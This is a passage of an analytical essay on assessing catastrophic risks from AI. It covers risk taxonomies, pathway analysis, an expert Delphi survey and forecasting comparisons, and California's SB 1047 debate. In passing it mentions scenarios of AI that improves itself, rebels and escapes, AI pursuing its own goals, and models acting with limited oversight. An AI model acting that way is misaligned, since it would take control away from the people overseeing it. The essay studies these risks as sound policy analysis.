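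In *aspect interaction analysis*, the assessor considers each pair of aspects and asks whether together they make a new pathway to harm possible, make an existing one worse, or turn it into a different one. Bottleneck analysis misses harms that require two aspects to change together, because it changes only one at a time. Some dangers require three aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of skilled reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network, which together allow a sophisticated attack that no two of them would.

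### From cause to harm, and back

Once assessors have identified a hazard, they trace its pathway in one or both directions. *Forward chaining* starts from the AI system and follows its capabilities through to harm. For example, a model that reasons well could find a software flaw, which an attacker could use to shut down infrastructure that people depend on. *Backward chaining* starts from the harm and works back to the conditions needed to produce it. For example, mass manipulation of a society would require detailed models of how people think, which would require strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour.

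Forward chaining is the natural method for a company with a new model to test. Backward chaining is usually better for drawing up a list of domains, because there are far fewer things people can't do without than things an AI system might do.

Wisakanto and colleagues mention a failure of emergency services as one possible endpoint, but they don't trace its causes. Tracing them shows how the method works. Suppose that for several days, many people across a country who call an ambulance don't get one in time, and thousands die as a result. For an ambulance to arrive, the call has to get through, somebody has to judge how urgent it is, a dispatcher has to send a crew, and a crew has to be free. A failure at any of these steps would be enough to keep ambulances from arriving in time.

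| Step that fails | How AI could cause the failure | What this requires of the AI | Success or failure of the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call gets through | Attackers use artificial voices to flood call centres with convincing false emergencies | Fluent speech, access to phone lines, thousands of copies | Success at something harmful |
| Somebody judges its urgency | A system that sorts calls underrates an unfamiliar kind of emergency in every region that uses it | Poor judgement in new situations, wide adoption | Failure at something useful |
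| A dispatcher sends a crew | An intruder forges instructions that crews accept as genuine | Hacking skill, knowledge of how dispatch works, network access | Success at something harmful |
| A crew is free | In a health scare, chatbots advise millions of worried people to call an ambulance | Advice that people trust, a very large number of users | Both, since each answer is reasonable but the total is a disaster |

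Emergency services also have fallbacks, such as backup call centres, radios and paper, so in every row the fallbacks have to fail too. They would most likely fail because staff had relied on software for so long that they couldn't work without it. Something like this happened in Britain in June 2023, without any AI, when a fault in the telephone company BT's system stopped nearly 14,000 emergency calls from connecting over about ten hours. The regulator, Ofcom, found that BT's first attempt to switch to its backup failed partly because the instructions were poor and the staff didn't know the procedure. There were no confirmed reports of serious harm, which is a good reason to doubt that a failure lasting hours would become a catastrophe, though one lasting days might.

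A literature search could probably find most of these causes, but in different places. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, for instance, they would fall under cyberattacks, overreliance, lack of robustness and perhaps false information. Working backwards groups them under the service that fails, which makes it obvious that one cheap precaution, regular practice at running the service by hand, would help against all four.

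A search would be most likely to miss the last row. It involves no attacker, malfunction or dangerous knowledge, so a company that tested its model for skill at hacking or biology would find nothing wrong. Testing one copy of the chatbot wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the harm depends on how many people get the same advice at once. Wisakanto and colleagues call this "correlation", one of 26 mechanisms they list by which a harm can spread or grow between the steps of a pathway.

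The exercise doesn't show that any of this is likely. Its results also depend on what the assessor already knows. Malicious callers were flooding emergency lines long before AI, and an assessor who didn't know that might have left out the first row.

### Putting numbers on a pathway

To estimate how likely a pathway is, an assessor breaks it into steps and multiplies their probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

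P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system able to flood call centres exists, that the chance of someone trying this on a national scale within five years is 1 in 10, and that the chance of such an attempt defeating the fallbacks for days is 1 in 100. The chance of all this happening is then 1 in 1,000. The last of the three estimates has to be the chance that fallbacks fail if an attack happens. Fallbacks are more likely to fail in a country whose dispatchers have depended on AI for years, and attackers may choose that same country, so using the ordinary failure rate would give too low an answer.

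Nobody knows such probabilities exactly, so the framework uses broad bands, mostly a factor of ten wide. Even so, if the estimates for three uncertain steps are each ten times too high, their product is a thousand times too high.

Severity also comes in bands, and the way Wisakanto and colleagues set them is unusual. The boundaries between their six levels come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it), starting at 21:

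21; 21 × 34 = 714; 714 × 55 = 39,270; 39,270 × 89 ≈ 3.5 million; 3.5 million × 144 ≈ 500 million

After rounding, the levels therefore begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues wanted each step to be larger than the last, at an increasing rate, because harm from AI could cascade from a local accident to a global one. The scale is convenient, but they give no evidence that disasters come in these sizes, so it is about as arbitrary as the thresholds in law.

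A more practical problem is how the framework combines results. When assessors still disagree after discussion, it keeps the highest estimate they can reasonably defend, and when a group of aspects has several scenarios, it reports the worst. This prevents averaging from hiding a serious danger. But the reported risk can only go up as a team adds people and scenarios, so a careful team could report a higher risk than a careless one for the same model.

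### Other ways to divide up the problem

The framework divides up both the AI system and the things it could damage. Other schemes start from the stage AI has reached, who is responsible, the form the risk takes, or what keeps people alive.

Turchin and Denkenberger classify AI catastrophes in a grid. Its eight rows are stages of AI development, from the narrow systems of the time, through "young" AI that is slightly better than humans and improves itself, to AI that has spread across the galaxy. Its ten columns are grouped by whose action or failure causes the catastrophe. They include human error, terrorism, people gambling with safety for profit, bugs in the AI, competition between several parties, and the absence of an AI that could have prevented some other disaster. A risk's row suggests how much time is left to prepare, and its column suggests whose behaviour has to change. The grid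 drew attention to some neglected risks, such as bioterrorists using narrow AI, and an AI that runs the world and then breaks down.

Most of the 80 cells are empty, and it is hard to know why. An empty cell might represent a danger nobody has thought of, a combination that makes no sense, or one for which Turchin and Denkenberger didn't give an example. The rows also assume a particular theory of how AI will develop. Today's general-purpose models don't fit it well, because they know far too much to be "narrow" but haven't followed the path of self-improvement, rebellion and escape that the later rows describe. If the theory is wrong, filling in the empty cells would be a waste of time.

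Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in *TASRA* (2023), sort large-scale harms by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting together, and whether they meant it. This gives six types:

1. Nobody in particular is responsible.
2. The effects are bigger than the makers expected.
3. The effects are worse than the makers expected.
4. The makers didn't care.
5. Criminals use AI as a weapon.
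6. States use AI as a weapon.

The scheme works like an engineer's fault tree, in which the branches at each fork cover every possibility, so any harm must belong somewhere. Critch and Russell admit that this alone doesn't make a scheme useful, since sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. They defend their own questions by arguing that the answers suggest where to look for new risks and which policies might work. In one of their examples, a chatbot does some good by persuading one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, but a million copies persuading a million people make the park unbearable. They classify this as an effect that is bigger than expected, and suggest that AI systems should act more cautiously when many copies are running.

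Chin describes each risk by seven features instead of putting it in one category:

- *intent*: whether anyone means to cause harm
- *competency*: whether the AI does harm by succeeding or by failing
- *entity*: whether humans, AI or both cause the harm
- *polarity*: whether one agent is involved or many
- *linearity*: whether events follow a simple chain or feed back on each other
- *reach*: whether outsiders suffer
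- *order*: whether the harm is direct or a knock-on effect

Deriving domains from these features helps identify remedies for each. Checking customers' identities helps against deliberate misuse but does nothing about accidents, for which investigating past failures is more useful.

Six of the features have two possible values and one has three, so there are 2⁶ × 3 = 192 combinations. Chin applies them to six well-known risks. The unused combinations could help people find new risks, though Chin doesn't use them this way. An assessor can take a familiar pathway and change one feature. For example, someone who starts with a deliberate flooding of the emergency lines and asks how the same thing could happen by accident arrives at the chatbots and the health scare.

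The seven features have a serious gap as a way of finding domains, though, because none of them records what gets damaged. Biological and other mass-casualty weapons get the same values as cyber-offence on six of the seven, although the weapons kill people directly and cyber-offence breaks into computers. Some values are also debatable. Chin classes the harm from such weapons as mostly confined to those directly involved, which is hard to accept for a pandemic. Chin acknowledges that the choice of features is subjective.

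The share crash of May 2010 shows how much these schemes can differ. Critch and Russell use it to illustrate harm that nobody in particular is responsible for. Chin treats it as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because traders had come to depend on algorithms over many years. In Wisakanto and colleagues' taxonomy, it would probably go under individuals' economic opportunities. All three classifications are reasonable, but a financial regulator could not tell from any of them that the problem was in the stock market.

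Avin and colleagues come closest to a list of domains, because they start from the critical systems people need to survive. These range from physical and chemical processes, through cells and bodies, to ecosystems and social and technical systems, with the higher systems depending on the lower ones. The second part of their scheme is how a failure spreads around the world. Dust can travel on the wind, a disease can travel through airports, and a computer worm can copy itself across the internet. Ideas can spread too, including instructions for making something dangerous. The third part is why people failed to prevent or limit the disaster, and the reasons range from one person's poor judgement to a lack of cooperation between countries.

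Under this scheme, the ambulance failure would probably stay a national disaster, because countries mostly run their own emergency services. It could cross borders if many countries used dispatch software from the same supplier.

The third part, failures of prevention, is the hardest to use. Avin and colleagues put critical systems and means of spread in a single table, but they found that adding failures of prevention would split every scenario into many smaller ones. A pandemic that starts because a government neglected to monitor animal diseases needs different precautions from one that escapes from a laboratory, even though both would spread in the same way and harm the same people. They understandably left this part out of the table, but the omission loses some of the most practical information. For example, they cite the Fukushima nuclear accident, before which the authorities supervising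 Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Governments that want to both regulate AI companies and help them grow could easily repeat that mistake.

Avin and colleagues' scheme of critical systems includes little about how AI would do the damage, so it combines well with the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues. An assessor could use the critical systems, which don't depend on any theory of AI, as endpoints and work backwards to the aspects of AI that could disrupt each one.

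### How complete can such an inventory be?

Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm. They aim to sample the possibilities widely and accept less detail about each danger.

One reason is the number of combinations, since n aspects make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The taxonomy's 10 groups of aspects make 45 pairs, and a small team could consider all of them. But its roughly 60 single aspects make nearly 1,800 pairs and more than 34,000 sets of three. The version of the method that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for ordinary use works mainly with groups. That is sensible, but a pair such as "reasoning" and "society" is so broad that an assessor could think about it for a week and still miss a specific case like the ambulances.

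For combinations of three or more, they advise assessors to collect known threats and think up new ones instead of checking every set. They also suggest filling the lower levels of the taxonomy from existing catalogues, including the MIT Repository. This advice is practical, but many of the worst scenarios need several things to combine, and for these the assessor again depends on what other people have already written, which the method was supposed to avoid.

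The categories can also narrow what assessors think of. Wisakanto and colleagues warn of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first example one sees. Their workbook, a spreadsheet that guides assessors through the process, offers sample disasters at each level of severity. These samples help assessors judge what "severe" means, but may also lead them to write variations on the same disasters. People can also miss gaps in a list that looks complete. In experiments, people who received a list with whole categories missing barely noticed. Assessors could reduce the problem with little effort by writing down their own worries before they open the workbook.

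It is also unclear when an assessment should stop. The Repository team used written rules for when to stop reading papers, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors decide when they have examined an aspect enough and ask them to record their reasons. Two competent teams could therefore produce quite different inventories from the same taxonomy. The deeper versions of the assessment also take more time and expertise than many organisations have.

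Wisakanto and colleagues compare probabilistic risk assessment with eight other ways of assessing AI, such as safety benchmarks and audits, and give it the top mark on seven of nine criteria. People tend to favor methods they developed themselves, so these high marks are weak evidence. The lowest mark they give it, for objectivity, is more informative because they had no reason to exaggerate that weakness.

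The paper's expert reviewers liked the method, especially the practice of working in both directions, but the paper doesn't include a full assessment of a real AI model or any evidence that the method finds dangers other methods miss. The workbook was still an early version in its first user tests. Researchers could get better evidence without much difficulty by giving several teams the same model and letting half of them use the taxonomy and the other half only the published literature. Independent experts could then judge which dangers were plausible without knowing which team had proposed them.

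## How do experts rank the domains, and what are their numbers worth?

Ranking the risks in an inventory helps decide which deserve money and attention first. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so there are no statistics to rank them by, and researchers ask experts instead. The most detailed attempt to rank a whole inventory is Saeri and colleagues' June 2026 survey of 272 experts. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Their rough ordering of the risks is useful, but the percentages are much less reliable than they look.

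### How the survey worked

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and may change their answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to famous colleagues, and exchanging reasons helps clear up misunderstandings. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk. They came from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds.

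The experts rated the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, but each rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels by how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

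The scale described each level for ten kinds of harm. Four of them show how it worked:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure (example) | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | A brief local power cut | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | A city-wide power cut | Election interference |
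| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Several countries without power | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

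A risk could reach the top level in any column, but the columns aren't well matched in severity. Someone who took the infrastructure example literally could count the brief 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal as a catastrophe. The scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set the top level to start at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They accepted the resulting gap because a sixth level would have made the survey harder to answer. One participant asked which level to choose for a loss in that gap.

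### What the experts answered

These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Experts rating it | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
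| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The average severities are so close that the order within the top five isn't meaningful. The intervals also overlap heavily, and the one for false information extends below 10 percent, so it isn't certain that this risk belongs among the 18. Saeri and colleagues say that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10 percent line. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how wrong such experts might be as a group.

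With pragmatic mitigations, the average severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 5 percent for all 24 risks and above 10 percent for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12 percent each, and power centralisation and "inequality and unemployment" at 11 percent each.

Ratings for competitive dynamics (races between AI developers or states) fell by about 10 points, and those for AI pursuing its own goals fell by 8 points to 9 percent. One expert thought developers could easily ease the competition by, for example, setting up a jointly owned insurer that policed its members. But Saeri and colleagues point out that the highest ratings had the most room to fall, so the size of a drop is weak evidence of how easy a risk is to reduce.

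In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5 percent), disinformation and influence (22.1 percent), and loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 percent each). Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation also ranked near the top by severity. This overlap is probably the study's most reliable finding, because the second question didn't depend on a severity scale or on who claimed expertise in what. Some other risks ranked differently on the two measures, such as overreliance on AI, which came eighth among the experts' worries but twentieth by severity.

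The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors were to each risk. They rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. Information was especially vulnerable to disinformation and loss of privacy, finance to fraud and security holes in AI systems, and national security to weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. Health care's vulnerability to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance was rated 4 out of 5.

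This ranking is a poor guide to infrastructure, because the survey put utilities in the same sector as shops, transport and warehouses. Experts had to give a single rating to both the power grid and supermarkets, even if they thought the grid was extremely exposed and supermarkets were not. The "information" sector was just as broad, covering telephone networks and data processing as well as films and publishing. A government choosing between protecting banks and power stations would need a more detailed survey.

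### Severity and attention in the literature

Experts gave competitive dynamics one of the highest severity ratings, but it makes up only about 1 percent of the risks catalogued in the MIT Repository. Dangerous capabilities, which experts gave the highest chance of causing catastrophe, also receive less coverage there than unfair discrimination. An organisation that set its priorities by counting entries would therefore be steered away from some of the risks that worry experts most.

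Researchers don't necessarily need to write ten times as much about races, because a race between developers harms people only through what the developers release. A paper on unsafe AI systems may therefore cover the consequences of racing without filing them under that heading. The experts, however, could include those consequences in their ratings of races. One raised a rating after deciding that competitive pressure was behind many severe scenarios, including companies cutting corners on safety and tensions between states. Another attributed a teenager's suicide partly to competition, reasoning that companies design chatbots to keep users engaged. The high severity rating is a good reason to look for ways to slow the race, but it doesn't add a catastrophe to those listed elsewhere.

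### Can the percentages be added up?

Suppose that each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that all of them were independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85,

or 85 percent. But if the 18 risks overlapped completely, so that either all of them led to catastrophe or none did, the chance would be only 10 percent. The same survey answers are compatible with both figures.

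Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high, because the outcomes are probably correlated. But that chance can't be lower than the chance of the most likely catastrophe, so it should be at least 21.5 percent if the experts' average for dangerous capabilities is right.

There is probably a lot of overlap, because catastrophes can cause each other, as when a cyberattack starts a bank run, and because experts may have counted one catastrophe several times. One expert gave a 40 percent chance of catastrophe from governance failure, explaining that weak regulation leads to racing and unsafe releases, with autonomous weapons as an example. The same catastrophe could also belong under competitive dynamics, weapons or dangerous capabilities.

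Saeri and colleagues reply that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, whereas "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what a model can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. They add that dividing the risks more finely would have made the survey too demanding for participants. Both points are reasonable, but the study's documents are inconsistent about whether categories overlap. In the supplement, the researchers say that they designed the taxonomy to have mutually exclusive categories and that this mattered for the survey, yet in a footnote to the paper they concede that these two overlap in practice.

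Press coverage made the figures sound more precise and more deadly. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons skills or do harm that "could kill millions". But the survey also counted a financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths as a catastrophe, and nobody can tell how much of the 21 percent reflects deaths.

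### How much damage is $100 billion?

The financial threshold of $100 billion is easier to reach if small losses are added together. The scale didn't specify whether to do this, but some experts did. One treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level for false information, which is the threshold divided over five years. Another pointed out that it would be "catastrophic" if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each spent a year out of work, even in a future that was going well for most people. If AI were responsible for 4 percent of the estimated $500 billion that cybercrime costs each year, the five-year total would meet the threshold.

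This may help to explain why environmental harm, at 12 percent with mitigations, ended up level with weapons and cyberattacks. A rough calculation shows how data centres' carbon emissions could pass the threshold. The International Energy Agency's *AI and climate change* estimates that electricity for all data centres causes about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, and that these emissions will grow by almost 80 percent over the decade. If they grew steadily from 2024 to 2030, they would total about 1.4 billion tonnes for 2026 to 2030. Each tonne would have to do about $73 of damage for the total damage to reach $100 billion.

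But much of that computing isn't AI. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, counted only data centres with evidence of AI hardware or of a design suited to it. They estimate emissions of 20.4 million tonnes in 2024 and 68.7 million in 2030. Assuming steady growth again, the total is about 263 million tonnes over the five years, so each tonne would have to do about $380 of damage.

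In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. At that price, five years of emissions from all data centres would do about $260 billion of damage, and emissions from AI data centres alone would do about $50 billion. The first figure is catastrophic on the survey's scale, while the second falls in the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic".

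Other choices also change the answer. Published estimates of data centres' emissions in about 2020 range from 38 to 330 million tonnes, according to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), depending partly on whether they include making the equipment. The $190 figure includes damage long after 2030, whereas the survey asked about harm within five years. If AI were widely used to manage factories, vehicles and buildings, it could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, far more than data centres would add, though the IEA sees no momentum towards this at present. An expert who rated a different risk asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI, a choice that could determine whether AI's effect on the climate is rated a catastrophe or a benefit.

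Some of the experts who rated environmental harm may have been thinking of something else, such as water shortages or the collapse of ecosystems. But if they reasoned along these lines, 12 percent is a fair answer to the question, though it doesn't mean that AI's environmental effects are as dangerous as its use in weapons.

The threshold also affects what governments should conclude. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, argues that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. That is clearly right for a million deaths, but less clear for $100 billion made up of many small losses, since societies tolerate larger total losses from ordinary crime.

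### Who answered, and what they had in mind

People who worry about AI are more likely to work on its risks and to answer a long survey about them. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them, or 20 percent, took part. The other 109 of the 272 participants came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. Of those who gave their region, 79 percent were from North America or Europe, and only nine participants worked at leading AI companies. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the results.

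Saeri and colleagues accept that volunteers may be unusually worried, and that experts may be most worried about their own field. They reply that general forecasters don't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. This defends the ranking better than the percentages, because knowing how a cyberattack works doesn't make someone good at estimating its probability. They also say that the experts' figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting websites. An error that large would matter, since a 20 percent risk and a 2 percent risk call for very different policies.

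The published percentages are means, so a few very high answers can raise them a lot. If eight experts say 2 percent and two say 90 percent, the mean is almost 20 percent, even though most of the group thinks the risk is small. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the chance of extreme outcomes, so this problem is worst for those estimates.

Some forecasters deliberately reduce the influence of high answers. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, asked its members about the risk of an accidental biological or chemical disaster. Their answers were 10, 2 and 0.8 percent, and the group used a geometric mean to combine them into 2.6 percent. An ordinary mean would have been 4.3 percent. Neither method is obviously correct, but anyone comparing two surveys needs to know which method each used.

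The experts also interpreted "pragmatic mitigations" differently. One imagined controls on computing power and compulsory safety tests before release. Another had in mind labels showing where content came from and the removal of harmful material. A third objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody runs a nuclear plant by cutting the cost of safety. The 12 percent for dangerous capabilities is therefore an average over different policies, and a government can't tell from it what its own policy would achieve.

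Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this. They kept the description short because they thought a more specific one, such as spending a certain share of national income, would anchor people on a number that meant little to them. People in the pilot test had also understood the phrase as realistic measures for the near future. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), however, did name the measures in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They asked 76 experts about 27 specific ones, on the assumption that the law required them and competent regulators enforced them. Between 70 and 91 percent of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would help. The survey shows which measures experts favour, but not how much any of them would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

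The Delphi rounds can clear up misunderstandings only if people reconsider their answers. To save time, the survey filled in each person's previous answers in later rounds, which probably encouraged some people to keep them. Participants also saw AI-written summaries of each other's comments, alongside the comments themselves. A poor summary could have swayed many people, although nothing suggests this happened.

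### Why forecasters give lower numbers

In forecasting tournaments, people predict events precisely enough that organisers can later score the answers. Participants often include "superforecasters", who have an excellent record on earlier questions. The largest tournament about existential risk was held in 2022. Its superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as at least about 800 million deaths, at 0.01 percent by 2030 and 2.13 percent by 2100, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

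Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their own more lenient definition. That must explain a lot of it, but a newer survey suggests it doesn't explain everything. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked its panel about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 percent. If such an event did happen, both groups saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these medians, a rough method, gives about a 16 percent chance by 2031 for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters.

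The forecasters gave *any* AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage a slightly lower probability than Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. Both surveys used the same financial threshold, but the forecasters' threshold for deaths was 20,000 times lower. Part of the difference in probability must arise because the forecasters were asked about a single event, which rules out adding up small losses, and because the Delphi study included intangible harms. The rest is probably due to differences between the two groups of respondents.

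*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* supports the same conclusion with a narrower question about biology. Its 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3 percent for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, a standard that models were at least approaching by 2025. Even the higher figure comes to only about 7 percent over five years (1 − 0.985⁵). If these experts are right, most of the 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks must come from something other than engineered pandemics.

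The lower numbers also have a weakness, because the forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that organisers have scored so far. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Both groups overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon from the air, so neither was simply prone to underestimating technology in general.

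People who underestimate what AI can do will probably underestimate its danger too. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08 percent if it progresses slowly, and 1 percent if it progresses rapidly, to the point of matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical work. With rapid progress, the chance by 2100 was 10 percent. Assuming rapid rather than slow progress therefore makes the risk by 2030 about twelve times higher, but it remains low.

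Forecasters can also misread a question, or their organisers can misreport it. In the institute's first report on this panel, the survey had asked people to predict what the panel would think, but the report presented their answers as predictions of what would happen. The institute revised the report after readers found the mistake, which is described in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

The tournament does little to show who is right about long-term danger. On the questions scored so far, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and the most accurate people were about as worried about existential risk as the least accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends, but the median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's. That is a good reason to prefer a group's median to one famous expert's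 guess, although a group can share the same mistake, as this one did about AI progress.

Discussion doesn't reliably remove the disagreement either. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out which events before 2030 would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. These figures differ by a factor of more than 150, so their average would not represent either group's view.

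The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, when the Delphi study's five-year period also ends. Five years without a catastrophe would be little evidence of whether the forecasts were accurate, since an event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen.

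## How do lawmakers use expert inventories to investigate before legislating?

Legislators seldom have the training to judge whether a 12 percent forecast of catastrophe is better than a 2 percent one, but they don't need it to investigate an inventory of possible harms. For each entry, they can ask who would be hurt, how good the evidence is and whether existing law already deals with it. California did something like this in 2024 and 2025 and kept unusually good records of the process. Several domains dropped off its list during that time, mostly without anyone arguing for their removal.

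### From a list to a bill

An inquiry starts with *terms of reference*, a statement of what a committee or expert group has to examine. If members take these from an inventory, each domain becomes a heading that needs its own witnesses. For electricity, a committee would want to hear from grid operators, security researchers and AI companies. Its staff would then check what the government can already do. They might find that a regulator can inspect a power company's computers but has no right to see test results for the AI models that attackers could use against those computers. The committee's report would propose a way to fill this gap, and somebody would draft the proposal as a bill.

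In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee went through most of these steps for one domain, finance, in a January 2026 report. A 2023 law lets the Treasury bring technology companies under the supervision of financial regulators if the financial system depends on them. The committee found that the Treasury had not yet used this power on any company and urged it to start. It also asked the regulators to run stress tests for AI-driven shocks. Neither recommendation needed a new law, and a committee that drafted a bill without investigating first might have spent a year creating a power that ministers already had. The Bank of England later decided to include advanced AI in its 2027 test, in line with the committee's advice, but the Bank was worried about the subject anyway, so it is unclear whether the committee influenced the decision.

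American states have a particular reason to examine their own powers, because Congress may not act. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) suggest that decision-makers concentrate on promising measures that don't need the federal government. They think disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers could fix some shortcomings fairly soon.

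### California's first list

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a very expensive AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". There were four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
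- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill did not define mass casualties, but it defined critical infrastructure by what its loss would do to safety, public health or the economy, so power, water, hospitals and banks could qualify.

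Nobody documented where the four harms came from. The bill's opening findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyber-offence but cite no study. One plausible source is the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill and whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-written the 2023 overview of catastrophic risks. The bill has clear counterparts to two of that overview's headings, malicious use and rogue AI, but none to races between developers, perhaps because a race is hard to define as a harm that one company caused.

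### The veto

California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 48 to 15, according to CalMatters (2024), but eight of the state's members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing it. Governor Gavin Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill. He wrote that it selected models by their cost and computing power, although a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting or for important decisions, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

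None of these is an objection to the four harms, and Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he also listed "current" risks that other bills addressed: threats to democracy, misinformation and deepfakes, loss of privacy, threats to critical infrastructure, and disruption of work. Critical infrastructure is on both lists, but the legislature had treated it as a possible site of catastrophe, while Newsom treated it as a present problem that state agencies were already analysing. Elections and work are only on Newsom's list, and they played little part in California's argument about catastrophe once he had assigned them to narrower bills.

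### The expert working group

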